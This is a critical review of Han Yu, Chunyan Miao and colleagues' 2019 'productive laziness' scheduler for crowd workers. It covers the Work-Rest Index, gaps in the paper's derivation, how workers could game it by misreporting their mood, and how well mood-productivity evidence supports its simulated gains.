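# Ethically aligned scheduling for "productive laziness": Han Yu and Chunyan Miao's 2019 proposal for work and rest

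## What the paper proposes and where its ideas come from

Computational Productive Laziness (CPL) is a scheduling rule for crowd work, which online platforms hand out task by task to a large pool of people. Software computes a number called the Work-Rest Index for each worker in each time slot, and uses it to recommend either an amount of work or a rest. Yu, Miao and colleagues (2019), in *Ethically Aligned Opportunistic Scheduling for Productive Laziness*, proposed the rule as a way for AI-run management to look after workers' wellbeing without giving up much output. In their simulation, workers under CPL reached about 90% of the completion rate of workers who never rested while they had tasks, and used about 70% of the effort.

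The paper has six authors. Han Yu and Chunyan Miao are computer scientists at Nanyang Technological University in Singapore, and much of the paper continues their earlier work on assigning tasks to workers who vary in reliability. Lizhen Cui was at Shandong University, and Yongqing Zheng worked both there and at Dareway, a software firm in Jinan. Simon Fauvel worked at an active-ageing research centre that Nanyang runs with the University of British Columbia, where Cyril Leung was in the department of electrical and computer engineering. Yu and colleagues presented the paper at the AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society in Honolulu in January 2019.

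### Crowd work and its software managers

Yu, Miao and colleagues define crowdsourcing in *Algorithmic Management for Improving Collective Productivity in Crowdsourcing* (2017) as getting services, ideas or content by asking a large group of people to contribute, usually online. Their standard example is Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid jobs where workers outnumber the people posting tasks by almost 20 to 1. They also count Uber as crowdsourcing, and the 2019 paper opens with DiDi Chuxing, the Chinese ride-hailing company, whose software matches drivers to trips as requests come in.

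No human supervisor could assign work on that scale. Algorithmic management is the use of software to do a manager's job, such as assigning tasks, setting schedules and judging performance. In a mild form, a platform sets one policy for all workers, such as penalties for those with a poor record, and leaves them to decide how to respond. Yu and colleagues thought this too blunt because it gives no individual worker advice on what to do next. They set out to provide that advice, first about which tasks to take on and later about when to rest.

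People tire or get bored over long sessions, but in 2019 Yu and colleagues found that existing schedulers mostly divided up the work, or used reputation and incentives to make people work harder, and left breaks to the workers. Some schedulers capped the number of tasks a person could receive, which limited working time indirectly. Other researchers had tried to improve workers' mood in the hope of better output, but they didn't recommend rest either.

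Yu and Miao argue that because a cap ignores how productive a worker is at a given moment, it can stop people when they are working best, which may hold down collective productivity. This objection is about output, and a worker might well prefer a cap because it is at least predictable. The case for scheduling rest therefore has two aims that need not coincide, helping workers and raising output, and the proposal depends on the claim that good timing can serve both.

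### Where "productive laziness" comes from

Yu and colleagues define productive laziness as the rule of thumb "work when you are highly efficient, and rest otherwise". CPL adds urgency as a second reason to work. If tasks have piled up or waited too long, the worker should work on them even when their efficiency is low.

To apply the rule, software needs some sign of when a person is efficient. Yu and Miao use mood, relying on the happy-productive worker thesis, which claims that good mood raises a person's productivity and bad mood lowers it. They take the thesis from a 2015 paper by the economists Andrew Oswald, Eugenio Proto and Daniel Sgroi. Given the thesis, a person's reported mood can be used to predict their output. The scheme therefore treats a worker in low spirits as a good candidate for a break, because an hour of their work would yield little.

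Yu and Miao credit the idea of productive laziness to the social sciences and cite a single study, "Buying time promotes happiness", which Ashley Whillans, Elizabeth Dunn and three co-authors published in 2017. The citation doesn't fit well, because Whillans and her colleagues asked whether people are happier when they pay to get out of chores. According to Medical Xpress' *Using money to buy time linked to increased happiness* (2017), which carries the University of British Columbia's announcement, they surveyed more than 6,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands about what they spent each month to free up time. Those who spent money this way reported greater life satisfaction, and the difference remained after the researchers controlled for income.

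A survey can't show which is the cause and which is the effect, so the team also ran an experiment with 60 working adults in Vancouver. Each participant got $40 to spend on saving time one weekend and $40 to spend on a material purchase another weekend. The researchers wrote in the Los Angeles Times' *Want to be happier?* (2017) that some paid for cleaning and others had groceries delivered. People felt happier after the time-saving purchase than after the material one.

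This design does not address work schedules, breaks, or the hours at which a person works best. The phrase "productive laziness" does not appear in the university's announcement or in the study's summary, which *Buying time promotes happiness* (Boyes, 2018) reproduces. Whillans comes closest in the announcement when she says that people who hire a cleaner "might feel like they're being lazy", a worry she then dispels.

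*The lazy project manager* (Taylor, 2009), an earlier conference paper subtitled "the art of productive laziness", used the phrase for advice to project managers. Taylor starts from the Pareto principle, the rule of thumb that 80% of results come from 20% of causes, and tells managers to find the 20% of their activity that matters and stop fussing over the rest. In a crisis, they should first filter out the problems that need no action from them, then delegate what they can and prioritize the rest. He aims to have other people solve about 80% of the issues.

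CPL chooses among hours, not among tasks as Taylor's lazy manager does. The 2019 paper borrows the name, but its definition seems to be original, and the source it cites supports only the more modest claim that free time is good for people.

Both older sources also differ from CPL in that the work goes to somebody else. Taylor's manager passes it to the team, and Whillans's participants pay a cleaner or a delivery service. *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age, gender, or income?* (2022), a later paper on buying time, lists taking a cab and ordering takeout among the time-saving purchases. Crowd workers are often the people who provide these services. When a driver or an image-labeller rests on CPL's recommendation, nobody takes over the tasks, so they stay in the worker's backlog and their deadlines still apply.

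Whillans and her co-authors also suggested, in the passages Boyes quotes, that buying time helps partly because it gives people a sense of control. Their participants decided which chore to drop. The study provides no evidence on whether a break recommended and timed by software has the same benefit.

### From assigning tasks to scheduling rest

CPL builds on surprise-minimization-value-maximization (SMVM), the task-allocation method in the 2017 paper. The "value" is the expected number of tasks done well. The "surprise" is growth in workers' backlogs, which the method measures by squaring each backlog and adding up the squares. Squaring penalises concentrating tasks on a few workers, since ten tasks on one worker count for 100, while five each on two workers count for 50.

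From these two aims Yu and colleagues derive a score for each worker:

score = motivation × reputation − backlog

Reputation is an estimate, from 0 to 1, of the chance that a person completes a task successfully, based on past work. Backlog is the number of tasks already waiting. Motivation is a weight that ranged from 5 to 100 in the paper's simulations. Suppose two workers both have a motivation of 20. One has a reputation of 0.9 and five tasks waiting, for a score of 13. The other has a reputation of 0.6 and no tasks waiting, for a score of 12. The first worker ranks higher, but two more tasks would lower that worker's score to 11 and put the second worker ahead.

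SMVM goes down the ranking and gives each worker a batch of tasks, up to a limit that depends on their speed and the usual deadline. It stops when the tasks run out or no remaining worker has a score above zero. Any remaining tasks wait for a later slot. Raising the motivation weight sends more tasks to the most reliable people. The authors show mathematically that this brings the expected quality closer to the theoretical best, but also raises the upper bound on average backlogs in proportion to the weight.

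A worker who wants time off under SMVM can set their motivation to zero. Their score then can't be positive, so they get no new tasks. Tasks already in the queue stay there. SMVM has no other provision for rest, and the worker has to decide when to use this one.

The 2017 paper also includes a large study with human participants, which the 2019 paper lacks. Between 2014 and 2016, 1,144 people in Singapore and China played a game called Agile Manager, in which they divided tasks among ten virtual workers. SMVM managed an identical team with the same incomplete information. The game's six levels combined three workloads (medium, high and overload) with two kinds of team, one in which the reliable workers were fast and one in which they were slow.

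Over 9,043 sessions, SMVM beat the human player 68% of the time, and 83% of the time at medium workload, which the authors say is the usual condition on platforms such as Mechanical Turk. Under overload it lost more sessions than it won, but its average score never fell below the players' because its wins were bigger than its losses. The players who did best against it favoured workers with a good reputation while also evening out the load. They did better than SMVM at high workload when the reliable workers were the slow ones, and under overload with either kind of team.

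This is decent evidence that SMVM assigns tasks better than most amateurs do. But the people in the study managed virtual workers, who don't resent or ignore a schedule. Yu and colleagues listed the effect of workers not following the recommendations as a question for later. They also planned to include workers' mood in the optimisation.

A scheduler that did so appeared the same year. Yu, Fauvel, Cui and Zhiqi Shen called it Affective Crowdsourcing, and it recommended work or rest based on the worker's current mood and the size of their backlog. Workers could adjust a setting for how much they wanted to rest. According to the 2019 paper, its weakness was that it ignored how long tasks had been waiting. If a worker has a few tasks in hand, the backlog can be too small for the scheduler to recommend work but too large for SMVM to send new tasks. The backlog then doesn't grow, and the scheduler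 can keep recommending rest until the deadlines pass.

The mood-based scheduler did not take into account how long tasks had been waiting, so a worker could fool it and go on resting by repeatedly reporting a bad mood. Yu and colleagues say that such schedules may not "make business sense". CPL's main addition is a counter that rises each time a worker rests while tasks are waiting. As the counter rises, CPL becomes more likely to recommend work. The "ethically aligned" scheduler therefore made rest harder to get than the mood-based one did. The change may still have been sensible, since expired tasks help nobody, and on a platform that pays per task they presumably cost the worker money.

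In the 2019 simulation, SMVM still assigns each task to a person, and CPL then schedules when that person should work on it. This matters for the ethical claim because the allocation serves a business objective, which the 2017 paper gives as maximising the crowdsourcing system's revenue. The paper rejects some standard formulations because they try to minimise individual regret, which "interferes with the revenue maximization objective".

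The ethical vocabulary came a year later, when Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) surveyed technical work on ethical decision-making by AI in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*. They sorted the work into four areas: exploring ethical dilemmas, frameworks for individual decisions, frameworks for collective decisions, and ethics in human-AI interaction. Schedulers that influence people belong to the fourth area. The researchers recommend starting from the Belmont Report, the 1978 American statement of principles for research on human subjects, when designing this kind of AI. The technology should respect people's autonomy, do more good than harm, and distribute its benefits and risks fairly among users. They point to the IEEE's guidelines on ethically aligned design for measuring those benefits and risks.

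The survey also lists SMVM and the mood-based scheduler among methods that build human values such as "collective wellbeing and work-life balance" into their objectives. That description is generous to SMVM, which spares the most reliable workers some overload by spreading tasks evenly but has no term in its formula for workers' wellbeing.

The 2019 paper reuses two ideas from the survey. The first is that people may exploit a system once they know it follows ethical rules. The survey's example is a child who disables an autonomous gun by spraying paint over its sensors, and the counterpart in CPL is a worker who falsely reports a bad mood. The second is that ethical AI must still achieve what its designers built it to do, so CPL has to balance wellbeing against output. The Belmont principles don't reappear. Yu and colleagues argue instead that CPL is ethical because it recommends breaks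 and lets people influence the recommendations. The operator sets how much rest should count, and the worker reports their mood.

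## How the scheduler chooses between work and rest

The platform sets the length of CPL's time slots. Each worker has a software agent that applies the rule using only that worker's data, so the agents don't need to exchange messages and adding workers doesn't slow the calculation.

### The model of a worker

Let q be a worker's backlog. If λ new tasks arrive during a slot and the worker completes μ tasks, the backlog at the start of the next slot is

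next q = max[0, q + λ − μ]

SMVM, the earlier allocation method, sets λ. CPL tries to influence only μ, which depends on the worker's effort and mood:

μ = ⌊ξ × m × μmax⌋

Here ξ is effort, the share of the worker's capacity used in the slot, and m is mood. Both run from 0 to 1. μmax is the worker's maximum productivity, the most tasks they can finish in one slot. The brackets mean rounding down to a whole number. A worker with a μmax of 10 who works at full effort completes 5 tasks at mood 0.5 and 9 tasks at mood 0.9.

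The platform estimates μmax from past work. Yu and colleagues suggest measuring mood either through self-reports in an app such as MoodPanda or with software that analyses images of the worker's face, as some in-car systems do with drivers.

The model takes mood as given. It has no equation linking rest to later mood or fatigue, so a break in the model doesn't restore anyone. A break can only move work to another time slot, where the same effort may produce more.

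### A counter that grows with rest

CPL's counter, the conceptual queue Q, starts at zero for each worker and changes like this:

next Q = max[0, Q + μmax × R − μ]

R is 1 if the worker had tasks waiting and completed none of them, and 0 otherwise. Each rest with tasks waiting adds the worker's maximum output for one slot to the counter, and each completed task subtracts one. Resting with an empty backlog leaves the counter unchanged. A worker with a maximum of 10 who rests once while tasks are waiting has to complete 10 tasks to return the counter to its earlier value, which at mood 0.5 takes two slots of full effort.

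Yu and colleagues show that Q can stay under control in the long run only if the average number of tasks completed per slot is at least the average amount that resting adds. So a worker with a maximum of 10 who completes 3 tasks per slot on average can spend at most 30% of slots resting while tasks wait. They argue that a scheduler meeting this condition will not leave tasks pending indefinitely.

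The condition limits how often a worker rests, but it doesn't track how long any particular task has waited. If a worker finishes one task in every slot, the counter never rises, even as the other tasks in the backlog get older. Tasks have deadlines in the model, but CPL doesn't use them in the counter or the decision rule.

### From congestion to the Work-Rest Index

Yu and colleagues combine the two queues using Lyapunov optimisation, a method for controlling systems of queues that engineers developed largely for communication networks. They cite a textbook by Michael Neely, an electrical engineer at the University of Southern California. In *Stochastic Network Optimization with Application to Communication and Queueing Systems*, Neely applies the method to problems such as sending data over wireless channels whose quality keeps changing.

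The method starts from a single number for how congested the whole system is, called a Lyapunov function. In CPL it is

L = ½ × the sum, over all workers, of (q² + Q²)

The squares have the same effect as in SMVM, so L is large when a few workers hold most of the tasks, or when workers have often rested while tasks were waiting. The drift is the change in L from one slot to the next, and a negative drift means congestion is easing.

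A scheduler that cared only about drift would have people work whenever they had tasks, and one that cared only about saving effort would never have them work at all. CPL aims to minimise a weighted sum of the two:

φ × effort + drift

The platform's operator chooses the rest weight φ, a positive number that sets how much congestion the operator will accept to save a unit of effort.

The trade-off is easiest to see for one worker. Completing a task when q is 8 lowers ½q² from 32 to 24.5, a drop of 7.5, or roughly q. It also lowers ½Q² by roughly Q. Each completed task is therefore worth about q + Q in reduced congestion. Full effort completes about m × μmax tasks and costs φ. Subtracting the benefit from the cost gives the Work-Rest Index, Ψ:

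Ψ = φ − (q + Q) × m × μmax

If Ψ is below zero, the work is worth the effort. The paper's Algorithm 1 turns this into a recommendation:

1. Compute Ψ from the worker's current backlog, counter, mood and maximum productivity.
2. If Ψ is below zero, set effort to q / (m × μmax) or to 1, whichever is smaller, and work out how many tasks that effort will complete.
3. Otherwise, set both effort and tasks to zero.
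4. Give the worker the number of tasks to do in this slot, where zero means rest.

The formula in step 2 sets the worker's effort just high enough to clear the backlog in one slot, or to full effort if the worker can't clear it in that time.

Raising φ raises Ψ and so produces more rest. One sentence in the paper reverses this, listing "more emphasis on worker wellbeing by system operators" among the things that should make a worker expend *more* effort. Elsewhere the paper describes a larger φ as letting workers rest more, which agrees with the formula, so the sentence is probably a slip, but an operator who relied on it would adjust φ in the wrong direction.

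### A mood threshold that moves

Rearranging the index gives a simpler way to read the rule. A worker with tasks waiting should work only if

mood > φ / ((q + Q) × μmax)

The right-hand side is a threshold for the worker's mood. It falls as tasks pile up and falls further after each rest, so CPL will schedule work at a lower mood the longer the worker has rested.

For example, a worker might have a maximum productivity of 10, a rest weight of 50, eight tasks waiting and no new tasks arriving. The counter starts at zero, and the worker's mood over three slots is 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9.

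| Slot | Mood | Backlog q | Counter Q | Mood threshold | Index Ψ | Recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 8 | 0 | 0.625 | 10 | Rest |
| 2 | 0.4 | 8 | 10 | 0.278 | −22 | 4 tasks at full effort |
| 3 | 0.9 | 4 | 6 | 0.5 | −40 | 4 tasks at 44% effort |

The rest in slot 1 adds 10 to the counter, which lowers the threshold enough for CPL to recommend work in slot 2. Completing four tasks in that slot reduces the counter to 6. In slot 3 the worker could complete nine tasks, so the last four take four-ninths of full effort.

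CPL recommended rest at mood 0.5 and work at mood 0.4, which is the opposite of "work when you are highly efficient". It can't predict mood, so it couldn't account for the later rise to 0.9. The worker still used less effort than someone who worked straight through and finished in slot 2 (1.44 slots' worth, compared with 1.75). With perfect foresight, the worker could have rested twice and done all eight tasks in slot 3, using 0.89 slots' worth of effort.

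The counter is at 2 when the backlog is empty and stays there until more tasks arrive. If eight more arrive, the threshold starts at 0.5 instead of 0.625, so earlier rest makes the next rest slightly harder to get.

The same φ sets a much higher mood threshold for slow workers than for fast ones. With three tasks waiting, a counter at zero and φ at 50, someone who can do 50 tasks per slot has a threshold of 0.33. Someone who can do only 2 has a threshold of 8.3, which is above the highest possible mood. The slow worker's counter also grows by only 2 per rest, so even in a perfect mood they would rest twelve times before CPL recommended work. Using one φ for the whole platform can therefore make slow workers miss deadlines even when they follow every recommendation. Scaling φ to each worker's speed would presumably help, but the paper doesn't propose it.

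### Workers who misreport their mood

In the 2019 paper, Yu and colleagues say the conceptual queue makes CPL "better able to deal with misbehaving workers trying to game the system", because enough rests will eventually outweigh a false report of bad mood.

Suppose the worker in the example always reports a mood of 0.1. The product of mood and maximum productivity is then 1, and the index is 50 − (8 + Q). The index is still 2 after four rests and falls below zero only after the fifth, so CPL first recommends work in slot 6. In the paper's simulation, workers had to complete tasks within three slots of receiving them. Under that deadline, all eight tasks would have expired well before CPL recommended doing any.

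Without the counter, the index would stay at 42 and CPL would never recommend work. The counter also carries over from one batch of tasks to the next. If expired tasks leave the backlog and eight new ones replace them every three slots, CPL recommends work in the third slot of the second batch and in most slots from the third batch on.

But the scheduler recommends only one task each time, because it also uses the falsely reported mood to estimate how much the worker can do. It ends up recommending two or three tasks from each batch of eight. So the counter prevents permanent rest, but a worker can still lighten the load a great deal by lying.

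If the worker keeps reporting a mood of zero, CPL always recommends rest, because the product of mood and the two queues is zero however large Q becomes, so Ψ stays equal to φ. CPL also always recommends rest if the reported mood stays below 1/μmax, which is 0.1 for this worker. The index may eventually fall below zero, but the number of tasks rounds down to zero, which CPL gives as a recommendation to rest.

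How well the counter works also depends on the worker's speed. If the worker's maximum productivity were 20 instead of 10, constantly reporting a mood of 0.1 would get them only one rest before CPL recommended work. Workers could therefore also game the system by working slowly, because the platform estimates maximum productivity from past output. If the worker in the example halved that estimate this way and then honestly reported a mood of 0.5 each time, they would get three rests instead of one before CPL first recommended work.

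Engineers have studied similar problems in wireless networks, where "opportunistic scheduling" means transmitting when the channel is good. In *A Game Theoretic Approach to Distributed Opportunistic Scheduling*, Banchs, García-Saavedra and colleagues (2011) considered stations that share a channel and are supposed to give up their turn when conditions are poor, though a selfish station can ignore this and take more than its share. Their algorithm responds with more aggressive settings that indirectly punish the selfish station, and they show that no station can gain by deviating.

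Reported mood has an even closer parallel in mobile phone networks, where a base station chooses which phone to serve based on the channel conditions the phones report. *Opportunistic Scheduling in Cellular Systems in the Presence of Noncooperative Mobiles* (Kavitha, Altman and colleagues, 2012) studies cases where some phones don't cooperate.

No result comparable to that of Banchs and colleagues exists for CPL. It would need an account of what a worker gains and loses by lying, which the paper doesn't provide. Those gains and losses may well depend on the platform. If CPL's output is only advice, a worker who wants a break can ignore it and has no need to lie. Lying becomes useful if the platform enforces the schedule or tracks who follows it. Where workers are paid per task, they lose money when tasks expire, and some may be more tempted to exaggerate a good mood so that CPL recommends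 work sooner.

### What the mathematics does not guarantee

Lyapunov optimisation usually appeals to designers because it comes with a proof. In its general form, a controller chooses an action in each slot to minimise a bound on drift plus V times a penalty. The penalty is whatever the designer wants to keep low, and V is its weight. In CPL, the penalty is effort and the weight is φ.

Neely (2010), in *Queue Stability and Probability 1 Convergence via Lyapunov Optimization*, sets out what follows if, in every slot,

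drift + V × expected penalty ≤ B + V × p* − ε × total backlog

Here p* is the target for the average penalty, usually the best that any policy could achieve, and B and ε are positive constants. When the inequality is summed over many slots, the drifts cancel, leaving only the difference between the last and first values of L. Since L can't be negative, dividing by the number of slots shows that the long-run average penalty is at most p* + B/V. The same sum limits the average backlog to an amount that grows in proportion to V. Doubling V therefore halves the bound on how far the average penalty can exceed p*, but loosens the limit on the backlog.

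A guarantee on waiting time is possible too. Neely, Saber Tehrani and Dimakis (2010), in *Efficient Algorithms for Renewable Energy Allocation to Delay Tolerant Consumers*, designed a rule for an energy supplier whose customers are willing to wait for wind or solar power. The supplier can also buy power elsewhere at a price that varies. A virtual queue grows by a fixed amount ε in every slot in which requests are waiting, and shrinks as the supplier delivers energy. The supplier buys as much as it can when

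real queue + virtual queue > V × current price

and otherwise buys nothing. CPL has almost the same form. Completing a task costs a worker 1/(m × μmax) units of effort, so that is the "price" of a task, and CPL recommends work when q + Q is greater than φ times this price.

Neely and colleagues prove that no request waits longer than (2V × highest price + largest new demand in a slot + ε) / ε slots, rounded up. With V at 50, prices of at most 1, new demand of at most 10 units per slot and ε at 5, the limit is 23 slots. The proof requires that the price have a ceiling and that the supplier be able to buy at least as much in one slot as customers can request. CPL satisfies neither condition. The effort price of a task has no upper limit as mood approaches zero, so a worker who reports zero can rest forever. A worker in a bad mood may also be unable to keep up with new tasks even at full effort.

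The 2019 paper contains no proof of a bound on effort, backlog or waiting time. Yu and colleagues had proved bounds for SMVM in 2017, for workloads within the workers' combined capacity.

Supplying the missing proof would be harder than copying the earlier one, because the derivation of the index takes a shortcut. Equation 12 in the paper gives an upper bound on the drift, and equation 13 gives the simplified objective that produces Ψ. To get from the first to the second, Yu and colleagues say that they keep only the terms containing μ, the number of tasks completed. But they drop the terms for the counter's growth, which also depend on the decision because they apply only when μ is zero. These terms add a penalty of Q × μmax + ½μmax² for resting. They also drop a smaller term, μ × λ, which favours working while new tasks are arriving.

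The omission changes the first decision in the worked example. Before slot 1, L is 32. If the worker rests, the counter rises to 10 and L rises to 82, so effort plus drift is 50. If the worker makes a full effort and completes five tasks, L falls to 4.5, a drift of −27.5, and the effort adds 50, for a total of 22.5. Working gives a lower value of the objective that CPL is supposed to minimise, yet the index selects rest. Doing a single task at 20% effort would lower the total further, to 2.5, because finishing even one task avoids the entire increase in L caused by resting.

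CPL's predecessor, described in *Mitigating Herding in Hierarchical Crowdsourcing Networks* (Yu, Miao and colleagues, 2016), avoided this problem. It used a similar conceptual queue to help workers decide when to pass tasks on to others. In every slot with tasks waiting, that queue grew by the worker's average intake. This growth was the same whatever the worker decided, so dropping the growth term didn't change which option was best. CPL makes the growth depend on whether the worker rests but simplifies the objective in much the same way.

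Neely allows a controller to miss the minimum in each slot by up to a fixed constant C, which makes the guaranteed gap (B + C)/V. CPL's error doesn't stay within such a fixed limit. When CPL recommends rest, the neglected term Q × μmax can be as large as φ divided by the worker's mood. If φ is 50, that is 100 at mood 0.5 and 5,000 at mood 0.01. Even if the platform set a minimum mood, the error could still grow in proportion to φ, so raising φ would not make the guaranteed gap disappear. Some other proof might work for CPL, but for now the evidence that it trades effort for output efficiently has to come from simulation.

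## What the simulation shows about effort and output

Yu and colleagues tested CPL on simulated workers whose reputation and maximum productivity came from Alibaba's Tianchi dataset, which covers 5,547 real workers. They cite a record of the dataset in the Synapse data repository (syn7373599) but don't say what the tasks were or how long a slot lasted. Still, they used more real data than in their 2017 simulation of SMVM, in which they took only the workers' reliability from a dataset and drew maximum productivity at random.

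Yu and colleagues generated the rest. Each worker got a new random mood in every slot, with all values from 0 to 1 equally likely. The workers followed every recommendation and never tired. The results therefore show how well CPL exploits productivity swings of the size they assumed. Most of CPL's advantage depends on whether people have such swings, which the simulation did not test.

### Five rules for when to work

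SMVM assigned the tasks in every run, so only the rule for working and resting differed.

| Rule | When a worker with tasks waiting works | Average share of tasks expiring |
|---|---|---|
| Max Effort | Always | Not given |
| Mood Threshold | When mood reaches a fixed level | 29% |
| Mood and Workload | When mood × backlog reaches a fixed share of maximum productivity | 30% |
| Affective Crowdsourcing | When mood and backlog together justify it | 7.5% |
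| CPL | When the Work-Rest Index is below zero | 5.4% |

Workers had three slots to complete each task, and the simulation ran for 10,000 slots at each load. The load ranged from 5% to 100% in steps of 5 points. At 100%, the number of new tasks per slot equalled what the whole workforce could complete in a perfect mood, weighted by reputation. Average mood was 0.5, so even Max Effort could not handle the heaviest loads unless reputations in the dataset were very low. With an average reputation of 0.8, for example, new tasks would exceed what the workers could complete once the load passed about 63%. The authors also varied each rule's own setting, trying rest weights from 5 to 100 for CPL and mood thresholds from 0.05 to 1 for the two threshold rules.

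Yu and colleagues describe the expiry figures as shares of tasks, but their formula averages the share of each worker's backlog that expires in each slot. A worker who received a new batch of tasks every three slots and did none of them would score 33% by this formula, even though every task expired. The ranking of the rules is probably more informative than the percentages.

As the load rose, CPL's completion rate settled at about 85%. That was 22% higher than the rate for Affective Crowdsourcing, the earlier mood-based scheduler, which implies a rate of about 70% for Affective Crowdsourcing. CPL also required more effort, which settled at around 60%, compared with between 20% and 40% under Affective Crowdsourcing and the threshold rules. Affective Crowdsourcing therefore got more done per unit of effort, although CPL got more done in total. Yu and colleagues call CPL's trade-off the most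 desirable of the five "from a system perspective". That is fair from that perspective, but a worker who cared mainly about rest could reasonably choose Affective Crowdsourcing.

Averaged over the rest weights, CPL used 69% of Max Effort's effort and reached 89% of its completion rate. The setting that most favoured work reached 99% of Max Effort's completion rate with 92% of the effort, and the setting that most favoured rest reached 78% with 53%. The abstract rounds the averages to "70% of the effort to complete 90% of the tasks" but omits that the 90% is relative to Max Effort.

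### Where the 90% comes from

The paper doesn't explain the size of this gain, but a short calculation from its assumptions comes very close to it. Suppose a worker always has tasks waiting and works only in the best share e of slots. Mood in those slots runs from 1 − e to 1, so it averages 1 − e/2. Someone who works in every slot has an average mood of 0.5. Since output is proportional to mood, the selective worker's output as a share of full output is

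e × (1 − e/2) / 0.5 = e(2 − e)

| Effort | Output by the formula | CPL's completions in the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| 92% | 99% | 99% |
| 69% | 90% | 89% |
| 53% | 78% | 78% |

A worker who used 69% of the slots without regard to mood would produce 69% of full output. The other 20 percentage points or so come from skipping the slots with the worst moods, which produce very little in this model. When tasks are always waiting, no rule can produce more than e(2 − e), which is the output of someone who works in exactly the best slots. CPL's results are close to that limit, so it picks slots well, but the assumption about mood determines how high the limit is.

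The match isn't proof, and some of it may be luck, because the simulation averaged over both low and high loads. At low loads workers run out of tasks, so a rule can save effort without losing output by holding tasks over for a better slot.

The formula also does not fit the reported result for the simple Mood Threshold rule, which should benefit from the same arithmetic. With a threshold of 0.5, a worker works in half the slots, at an average mood of 0.75, and should produce 75% of full output. Averaged over the 20 thresholds that Yu and colleagues tried, the rule should yield about 64% of full output for 47.5% of the effort. Yet they place both threshold rules on the line where output is proportional to effort, and they do not explain why.

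A fixed threshold is the obvious simple alternative to CPL. If it performs as the formula implies, much of CPL's apparent lead in output per unit of effort disappears. CPL could still be better at meeting deadlines, since a fixed threshold doesn't change with the amount of work that has piled up.

### What "superlinear" means here

Yu and colleagues describe CPL's result as superlinear productivity, a term they take from Sornette, Maillart and Ghezzi's 2014 study of open-source software, *How Much Is the Whole Really More than the Sum of Its Parts?* The study found that a project's output tends to grow faster than its number of active developers. In a typical project, doubling the number of developers multiplied output by about 2.5. One of the study's two proposed mechanisms is interaction between developers. *A theory of discrete hierarchies as optimal cost-adjusted productivity organisations*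 treats superlinear productivity as established for groups of fewer than 30 to 50 people, but allows that in larger groups output may grow only in proportion to size, or more slowly.

In CPL, total output is the sum of what individual workers complete. The scheduling agents exchange no messages and the workers don't help each other, so two identical workers with enough tasks complete twice as much as one. The model gives no basis for the paper's claim that collective productivity is "larger than the sum of individual productivity".

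In the simulation, the proposed approach produces more output per unit of effort than Max Effort. The authors also write that extra effort brings "a disproportionally larger increase in collective productivity", but their figures show diminishing returns. Going from 53% to 69% of full effort adds 11 points of output, or about 0.7 points for each point of effort. Going from 69% to 92% adds 10 points, or about 0.4 for each point of effort.

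Diminishing returns are the better argument for rest. If the last hours of work produce the least, workers can give them up with little loss to anyone. But the argument holds only if output varies that much from hour to hour.

### How much mood changes real output

In CPL's model, a worker in a perfect mood produces twice the average and a worker at mood zero produces nothing. The calculation above extends easily to weaker effects. Let s be the gap between output in the best and worst moods, divided by average output. If mood is still uniform and output rises in a straight line with it, working in the best share e of slots yields

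e + s × e(1 − e)/2

The model sets s = 2, which gives e(2 − e) again. If mood had no effect on output, s would be 0 and 69% of the effort would produce 69% of the output.

Yu and colleagues cite a 2015 paper by Oswald, Proto and Sgroi to support the link between mood and output. In its main experiment, some participants watched a comedy clip before doing paid arithmetic, while others watched something neutral. Treatments of this kind raised output by 10–12%. With s at 0.12, 69% of the effort would yield about 70% of the output, so timing would add almost nothing. This underestimates the benefit of timing, because a comedy clip doesn't move people from their worst mood to their best. The experiment supports the claim that people produce more in a better mood, but it gives no reason to think that output falls to zero in a bad one.

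Field evidence allows for a larger effect. In *Does Employee Happiness Have an Impact on Productivity?*, Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2022) studied telephone sales staff at 11 British Telecom call centres. For six months they emailed 1,793 workers a weekly question about how happy they had felt and matched the answers to sales records. Good sales can make people happy, so a correlation alone would have been weak evidence that happiness raises sales. The researchers therefore used changes in mood caused by the weather. Gloomy weeks lowered workers' mood in buildings with many windows but not in those with almost none. Calls came from all over the country, so the weather at a call centre had little effect on its customers.

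Bellet and colleagues found that one extra point of happiness on a scale from 0 to 10 raised weekly sales by about 12%, or roughly 3 sales on a base of 25. Extrapolated linearly over the whole scale, this gives s = 1.2, and 69% of the effort would then yield about 82% of the output. An earlier version, by Bellet, De Neve and Ward (2020), found 18–24% more sales per standard deviation of a worker's own happiness, which converts to 77–80% of the output for the same effort. The later estimate is preferable. The Wellbeing Research Centre's *How we feel matters at work* (2023), the Oxford announcement of the published article, also gives 12%.

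The gain depended on the kind of work. According to the Wellbeing Research Centre, it was closer to 20% per point for complex calls, such as negotiating or selling bundles of products. Extending that rate over the scale gives s = 2, the value CPL's model assumes. Bellet and colleagues found a negligible effect for routine order-taking.

| Assumed effect of mood | s | Output from 69% of effort |
|---|---|---|
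| None (close to the finding for routine orders) | 0 | 69% |
| Gain in the 2015 laboratory experiments, taken as the full range | 0.12 | 70% |
| British Telecom sales, 2020 estimate | 0.76–1.01 | 77–80% |
| British Telecom sales, 2022 estimate | 1.2 | 82% |
| Complex sales calls only | 2 | 90% |
| CPL's model | 2 | 90% |

Much crowd work, such as labelling images, looks more like order-taking than negotiation, so I'd put it in the top half of this table.

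The call-centre conversions are rough. The weather shifted people's moods by small amounts, and nobody knows whether the same slope holds across the whole mood scale. One person's moods usually don't cover that scale evenly, either. If the spread is set to match the week-to-week variation that workers reported, s falls from 1.2 to about 1 and the yield falls to 80%. The study also compared whole weeks, while a platform would presumably want to schedule rest over hours or minutes.

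### Crowd workers' moods, and a contrary result

People's moods are unlikely to be uniform. Qiu, Gadiraju and Bozzon (2020), in *Just the Right Mood for HIT!*, asked 600 workers on Mechanical Turk to pick a picture matching their mood before they started a batch of small tasks. About 74% chose a pleasant mood, 23% an unpleasant one and 3% a neutral one. Some people in a bad mood may not have logged on, which would mean they were already timing their own work to some extent.

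Qiu and colleagues found that workers in pleasant moods produced results of over 20% higher quality. They measured quality as accuracy, which CPL's model leaves out of the link between mood and output, and they compared different people, who may differ in more than mood. But suppose a good mood raised the same person's useful output by 20%, and each worker were in a good mood three-quarters of the time. Resting through every bad mood would then save 25% of the effort and lose 22% of the output. Under CPL's model, the loss would be only 6%.

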